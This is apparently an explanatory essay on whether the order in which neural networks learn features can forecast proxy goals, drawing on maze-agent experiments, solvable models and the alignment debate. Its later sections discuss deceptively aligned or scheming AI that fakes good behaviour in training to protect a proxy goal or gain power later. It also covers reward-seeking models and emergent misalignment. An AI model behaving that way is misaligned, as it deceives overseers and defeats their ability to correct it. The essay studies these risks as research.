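- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.
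- Existing preferences suppressed new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.
- When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences a lot. When they shared none, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

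### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences from the training history, Brown and Young replace the network, which has 4.8 million weights, with ten numbers, $w$. They call the method latent policy gradients. An object is a list $\phi$ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape, equal to 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. The agent's value for the object and its probability of reaching it, when no other object is present, are

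$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,\qquad p=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

The saliency matrix $S$ sets how fast the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. Each training stage becomes a simulated gradient ascent on $p+\tau h(p)$, where $h(p)$ is an entropy term that keeps $p$ below 1. For a stage with goal $\phi$ and no distractor, the gradient is

$$\nabla_wJ=(1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi$$

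The factor $p(1-p)$ also appears in the two-action policy-gradient equation. The simulation always moves $w$ in the direction $S^T\phi$ and stops when $v=1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so training on a goal ends when $v$ is about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time.

All the settings of $w$ that give the goal this value form a flat surface in ten dimensions, and $S^T\phi$ points straight at it. A training stage therefore projects $w$ onto the nearest point of that surface. In terms of the value of each feature, $u=Sw$, the projection is

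$$u\;\leftarrow\;u+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot u}{\phi\cdot K\phi}\,K\phi,\qquad K=SS^{T}$$

$K$ acts like a kernel between features. Its fitted diagonal entries are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, and its entry between crosses and diamonds is −0.8. The table applies the projection to agents that start with all values at zero.

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
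|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives the red cross a value of 0.60 because the cross is red. The second stage only has to add the remaining 0.83, so it adds less value to crosses than training from scratch would. It barely changes the value of diamonds because no diamonds appear in the maze during that stage. By this calculation, the final agent would choose a red diamond over a red cross about 56% of the time, although the second stage rewarded only the cross.

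The calculation depends on $K$, which Brown and Young obtained by fitting the model's 57 parameters to the agents' observed choices. All 298 agents share these parameters, which are 55 entries of $S$, $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$. Forecasting preferences for new kinds of object would therefore require training and testing agents on those objects first, whereas the theory of word embeddings computes its learning order from the corpus.

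### How much the order of training matters

Brown and Young compared the model with several variants. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted shares of choices are from the observed ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
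| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

A model fitted only to agents with one goal predicted the preferences of agents with two goals far better than guessing. This result is the closest these experiments come to a forecast. Ignoring the first stage raised the loss on all agents by 35%, while ignoring only the order of the stages raised it by about 1%. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

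The average probably understates how much order can matter. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and 8 had the same goal twice, so order could make a clear difference to at most 40. One-stage agents have no order. After fitting to one-stage agents, ignoring the order raised the loss on two-stage agents by 9%. This test measures the effect of the order in which experimenters set the goals, not whether an agent learns colour before shape within a single stage.

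When fitted to all the agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure was 79.03% when counting only episodes in which the agent reached an object, so part of the model's success comes from predicting when agents reach nothing. Brown and Young used one architecture, one algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages. They trained each agent from a single random seed, though they argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

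The preference for shape may not carry over to other networks or images. Brown and Young attribute it to their convolutional network, but the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues also used one and chose the yellow gem over the red line.

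## Whether learning order can forecast proxy goals

Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences by fitting a model to the choices of similar agents. A forecast based on learning order would have to come earlier, from the training data, the network and its starting weights. The case for such a forecast has five steps:

1. The designers can write the proxy and the intended goal as features, and they know the statistics of both in the training data.
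2. A theory of training tells them which feature the network will learn first.
3. That feature comes to control the network's behaviour.
4. It stays in control as training continues.
5. In new situations, its control amounts to pursuing a goal.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. A failed step would not show that a system is safe, because a network can also adopt a proxy late. Marty and colleagues' networks, for example, switched to the watermark only on the largest datasets.

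### Naming the features in advance

In small experiments, the designers know the proxy because they built it. For example, whoever puts the coin at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level knows that running right earns the same reward as seeking the coin. The theory of word embeddings goes further by deriving both the features and the order in which they are learned from counts of word pairs, but only for a shallow model whose sole task is to fit those counts.

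For other networks, someone has to list the candidate features, and people miss some. Brown and Young cite work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned on unrelated topics. A forecaster who had compared only "write secure code" with "write insecure code" would have left this broader misalignment off the list.

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, could supply candidate features. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts can find different features, so the list of candidates would depend partly on chance.

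The formulas are harder to apply to a pretrained language model. Suppose the intended goal is to follow the user's instructions within ethical limits, and a proxy is to give answers that human raters like. Applying any of the formulas requires knowing how strongly each goal correlates with the training signal, how much each varies across prompts and how far the two overlap, and nobody has these numbers. Simon and colleagues remark that even a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels is very hard to write down, and an intended goal is surely harder.

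Researchers might be able to measure the two goals even when they cannot define them. They could collect prompts on which the goals lead to different answers and observe how training on some of these prompts changes the answers to the others. They would still need to know which two goals to compare.

### Predicting which feature comes first

The order that a solvable model predicts can reverse depending on the size and balance of the initial weights, the optimizer, or the reuse of training examples. Designers know these settings, so a general enough theory could account for them. Pretraining is harder to account for because it gives some features a head start of unknown size.

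The two-pathway network from the Waterbirds example shows how much a head start can matter. Suppose the intended feature and the proxy agree on every training example, and the proxy again enters at three times the strength. Whatever the starting strengths, when the intended feature's pathway grows by some factor, the proxy's pathway grows by the cube of that factor. Learning stops when their combined output fits the labels. This gives the following results.

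| Starting strength, intended feature | Starting strength, proxy | Share of the final output from the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 98% |

The training data are the same in all four rows, so someone who studied only the fine-tuning data could not tell whether the network would end up relying on the proxy or the intended feature.

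This problem may be avoidable for language models. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning keeps a language model close to its linear approximation. If that is right, the kernel at the pretrained weights sets the order of learning, and researchers could estimate that kernel before fine-tuning starts. They already use such kernels to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

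A forecaster could then apply the condition that Fazla and Hashemi proved for a simple lazy model. For example, with kernel strengths of 0.6 for the proxy and 0.5 for the intended goal, the network would start by following the proxy if the two agree on 95% of the training examples, but the intended goal if they agree on 90%. The condition would cover only the beginning of fine-tuning on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers change the data.

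### From learned first to in control

Many features that networks learn early do not end up controlling their answers. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Saphra and Lopez that language models acquire syntax before semantics, but this does not imply that a trained model chooses its words by syntax alone. In the solvable models, an early feature controls the output because the network has learned nothing else yet. This is a good reason to expect the feature to control the output for a while, but only a weak reason to expect it to do so at the end of training.

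For agents, a forecast also has to specify which network's learning order it predicts. In CoinRun, the critic valued the end wall while the actor ran through it, so an accurate forecast for the critic would have been wrong about the agent's behaviour.

Researchers can easily test copies of the network saved during training on examples where the proxy and the intended goal disagree, to see which one it follows. Measuring this early in training may be better than forecasting it. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained copies of a language model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model would memorize.

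### Whether the early feature keeps control

How much learning order affects the final model depends on what alignment researchers call path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes to training can alter how the final model generalizes, and early interventions are powerful. A theory of which solutions training favours then has to account for the order of learning. If path dependence is low, training produces much the same model regardless of these details, and the order is of little use for predicting the result.

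Studies conflict on how path dependent training is. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests low path dependence. They also report that the representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve, although Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that this depends on the measure of similarity. By contrast, Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which, close to the point where an ability first appears, runs that differed only in random variation fell into clusters that generalized differently and used different internal mechanisms. The evidence from Brown and Young's agents is mixed, since their early values persisted but a model that ignored the order of the stages fitted almost as well.

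If no training example separates the proxy from the intended goal, the loss cannot correct a network that learns the proxy. The network then keeps whatever mixture of the two it had when the error reached zero, unless something other than the loss favours one of them.

A preference for simple solutions could do that, and it need not favour the intended goal. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on Bayesian statistics, which weighs all possible solutions at once and so has no order of learning. In the leading approximation, the favoured solution is the one with the smaller value of

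$$nL+\lambda\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ the average loss per example and $\lambda$ a measure of the solution's complexity. Suppose the intended solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a complexity higher by 50. The simpler proxy wins until about 55,000 examples. If the two losses are equal, the proxy wins however many examples there are. The paper warns that many data distributions could lead a system to a simple and dangerous substitute for human values. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so how far this carries over to real training is uncertain, but it shows that low path dependence would be no protection against proxies.

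Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* asks whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. It discusses arguments about the path that training takes, but notes that they may be irrelevant if training ends at the kind of model gradient descent most favours, whatever the path.

### What the alignment debate assumes about order

Much of this debate goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is itself an optimizer, searching for actions that score well on some internal objective. Hubinger explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" was chosen as the opposite of "meta" because the extra optimization happens one level below the training process. A mesa-optimizer is proxy-aligned if its objective is a stand-in that matches the intended one in training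 but differs from it elsewhere.

Proxy alignment alone implies nothing about learning order, but the paper's notions of corrigible and deceptive alignment do involve it. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, quotes the definitions of these two notions. A corrigibly aligned system has an objective that points to its own model of the training goal, so its objective improves as that model improves. A deceptively aligned system knows enough about the training goal to look better than it is while keeping a different objective. This requires its own objective and its understanding of the intended one to form separately.

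Hubinger argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that training favours deception whether path dependence is high or low. When it is low, he thinks a bias towards simple models favours deceptive ones. A bias towards fast computation would favour aligned ones, but he doubts that developers who imposed that bias could stay competitive.

In the high path-dependence case, the argument for deceptive alignment depends on the order in which a model learns things. According to *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, the model learns a rough proxy early, and improving that proxy then brings diminishing returns. The returns to understanding the world fall more slowly, so the model probably learns about its own training before its proxy becomes exact. It can then behave well to protect the proxy, and the training signal no longer corrects the proxy.

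The solvable models support the part of the argument about diminishing returns, since the intended feature grows much more slowly once the proxy has levelled off. They don't address the rest of the argument, because none of them includes an understanding of the world that competes with the proxy for improvement.

*Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (Wheaton, 2023) assumes a different order and reaches the opposite conclusion. A deceptive model needs four things: goal-directed behaviour, goals that extend beyond a single training episode, an understanding of the intended goal, and awareness that it is in training. Wheaton expects understanding of the intended goal to come first. Pretraining on text teaches concepts such as following directions and ethical limits, but it scores each predicted word separately, so a model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy now for an advantage later.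 Fine-tuning then only has to point the model at a concept it already has. If a proxy goal leads to worse answers on some training examples, the gradient corrects it before long-term goals develop.

This corresponds to the last row in the table of starting strengths, where the intended feature has a large head start and the proxy has none. One objection is that human writing is full of long-term plans, deception and people who please their superiors, so a model that learns to predict it acquires those behaviors too. The second row, where both features start at 0.1 and the proxy supplies 86% of the output, may then be more accurate. Another objection is that the reward in fine-tuning may track what raters approve of rather than what the designers want. Wheaton excludes models that pursue reward directly from the argument, and considers them a more plausible danger than deceptive ones. Developers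 may also change the goal between stages of training, and a model that learned the first goal well might then try to protect it.

The dispute is partly about how often the proxy and the goal differ in training. Wheaton notes that researchers have mostly produced misaligned networks by deliberately building a perfect proxy into the training data, and finds it hard to imagine a perfect proxy for following directions across diverse tasks. This is a fair criticism of CoinRun as evidence about language models, but training can produce a misaligned network even when the proxy is imperfect. In the grid-game experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training did not find the intended goal until between 1% and 10% of levels distinguished it from the proxy, and nobody knows the corresponding share for a language model.

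Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, gives early learning the largest role. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a system first learns simple reactions to particular situations. These reactions influence which situations it meets next, and therefore which computations later rewards can strengthen. When the system learns to plan, its plans serve the values it already has. It ends up with a collection of values rather than a single proxy that one could compare with the intended goal.

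Shard theory requires a model's behavior to affect what it learns from next, as it does in policy-gradient learning. In the three-action example, a proxy that started out more common than the intended action crowded it out, although both earned the same reward. Brown and Young's agents kept old values and formed weaker new ones as a result. However, the tree-cutting agents in Shah and colleagues' experiment gave up their early habit after it stopped earning reward, though this took a long time. Ordinary pretraining lacks this feedback because the model's predictions do not change the text it sees next. If shard theory is right, the order of learning probably matters most in the reinforcement learning stage.

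### Whether control amounts to a goal

Even if a feature continues to control behaviour, it may do so only through fixed reactions. Brown and Young's agents ranked objects consistently, which is some evidence of preferences but doesn't show that an agent would find another route to its favourite object if someone blocked the usual one. A network that classifies by background doesn't pursue objects at all.

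The solvable models do not help distinguish a goal from a fixed reaction, because they describe how strongly an output depends on a feature and none of their agents plans. The RL perceptron receives fresh random inputs whatever it does, so it cannot bring about an outcome in its environment. Experiments can instead block an agent's usual path, move the target or change the controls, and check whether the agent still reaches the same outcome. Langosco and colleagues give such tests a statistical form by comparing a goal-directed explanation with a fixed-reaction one, though only in small environments.

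### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues argue that the solvable models are part of an emerging theory they call learning mechanics. They offer five kinds of evidence: solvable models, simplifications that appear in infinitely large networks, simple empirical laws, progress in understanding training settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that different networks share. They want the theory to make quantitative predictions, with an explicit account of where it fails. One of their hopes for safety is that it will identify the variables that matter in large models, because governments will find it hard to regulate a technology without a clear description of it.

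They do not claim that a mechanics of learning will explain goals. They write that it will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own, and they look to interpretability to connect it with the study of models' goals. Simon told Imbue, an AI company that supports the work, that it is very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

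The programme's best-known practical success is a rule for scaling settings such as the learning rate with a network's width, which lets engineers tune these settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. The rule predicts which learning rate will work in the large network, but not what that network will learn.

A forum post, *Quick Paper Review*, is sceptical of the whole case. The reviewer thinks the field has mostly explained phenomena that people already knew about, and that engineers could have found even the scaling rule by experiment or with simple toy models. Engineers had told the reviewer that this kind of academic theory was not useful in practice for large language models. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithm inside any particular network, so it could not be used to audit one.

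A reader replied that the theory is impressive, and that its trouble connecting to frontier language models suggests looking next at the data. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, the reader said, but it is unclear how anyone could tell that from the three loss functions alone. The reviewer answered that the data can't be the whole explanation, because a rock does not generalize however much data it is given, and asked why a theory of data would be more useful than the existing theory.

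For proxy goals, the reader has the stronger point, because equations for two competing features already exist in several forms, but we lack the numbers to put into them for "follow instructions" and "please the rater". The reviewer is right that the network also matters, since the same data can produce different learning orders under different architectures and optimizers. Simon and colleagues say that both theories are needed, and that partial theories can be useful long before anyone explains a whole language model. A forecast for one known proxy in one fine-tuning run would be such a partial theory.

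### A test that would count

Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict, before training, what a model will do. The main exception is the loss, which laboratories predict from model size and computing budget. As an example of a good prediction, they cite Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 cm long and inferred that a moth with a tongue of similar length must live in Madagascar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

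The equivalent for learning order would be a forecast registered before training. One team would build a set of tasks, each with a known proxy, and vary the proxy's strength, the share of examples that contradict it and the starting weights. The forecasters would receive the data, the architecture, the optimizer and the starting weights, but no agents already trained on those tasks. For each task they would publish:

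- which feature the network will learn first, and roughly when;
- which one its behaviour will follow at several points in training and at the end;
- what it will do in new situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different outcomes, including some where the usual route to the proxy is blocked.

The last item would determine the forecast's score, and the others would help locate the error if the forecast failed. If the forecast got the learning order right but the final behaviour wrong, path dependence would be lower than the forecasters had assumed. If the agent followed the proxy until someone blocked its path and then wandered, the forecast would have identified a shortcut rather than a goal.

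The tasks would have to be balanced, so that the network ends up with the proxy in half of them. With 20 such tasks, a forecaster who guessed at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the network ended up with the proxy in 16 of the 20, anyone could get 16 right by always predicting the proxy. Each task would also need to be run with several random seeds, because in some networks the order in which features are learned depends on the starting weights. The forecasters would give probabilities.

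The theory should also have to forecast better than methods that take less work. Developers could test an early copy of the network on separating examples, or they could fit a model to previous runs, as Brown and Young did for preferences and Deng and colleagues did for the onset of reward hacking. A theory that did no better than these methods might still explain the result, but developers would have little reason to use it.

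A harder version would keep the proxy secret, so forecasters would have to find the candidates in the data themselves. A version for language models could follow the design of the OLMo experiments, in which Huang and colleagues mixed artificial tasks into ordinary text at frequencies they controlled. Researchers could plant both an intended rule and a proxy in the pretraining text, fine-tune the model with a reward it can earn by following either rule, and then test it on questions where the two rules lead to different answers. They would know how often each rule appeared in pretraining, which nobody knows for the goals that developers actually want their models to adopt.
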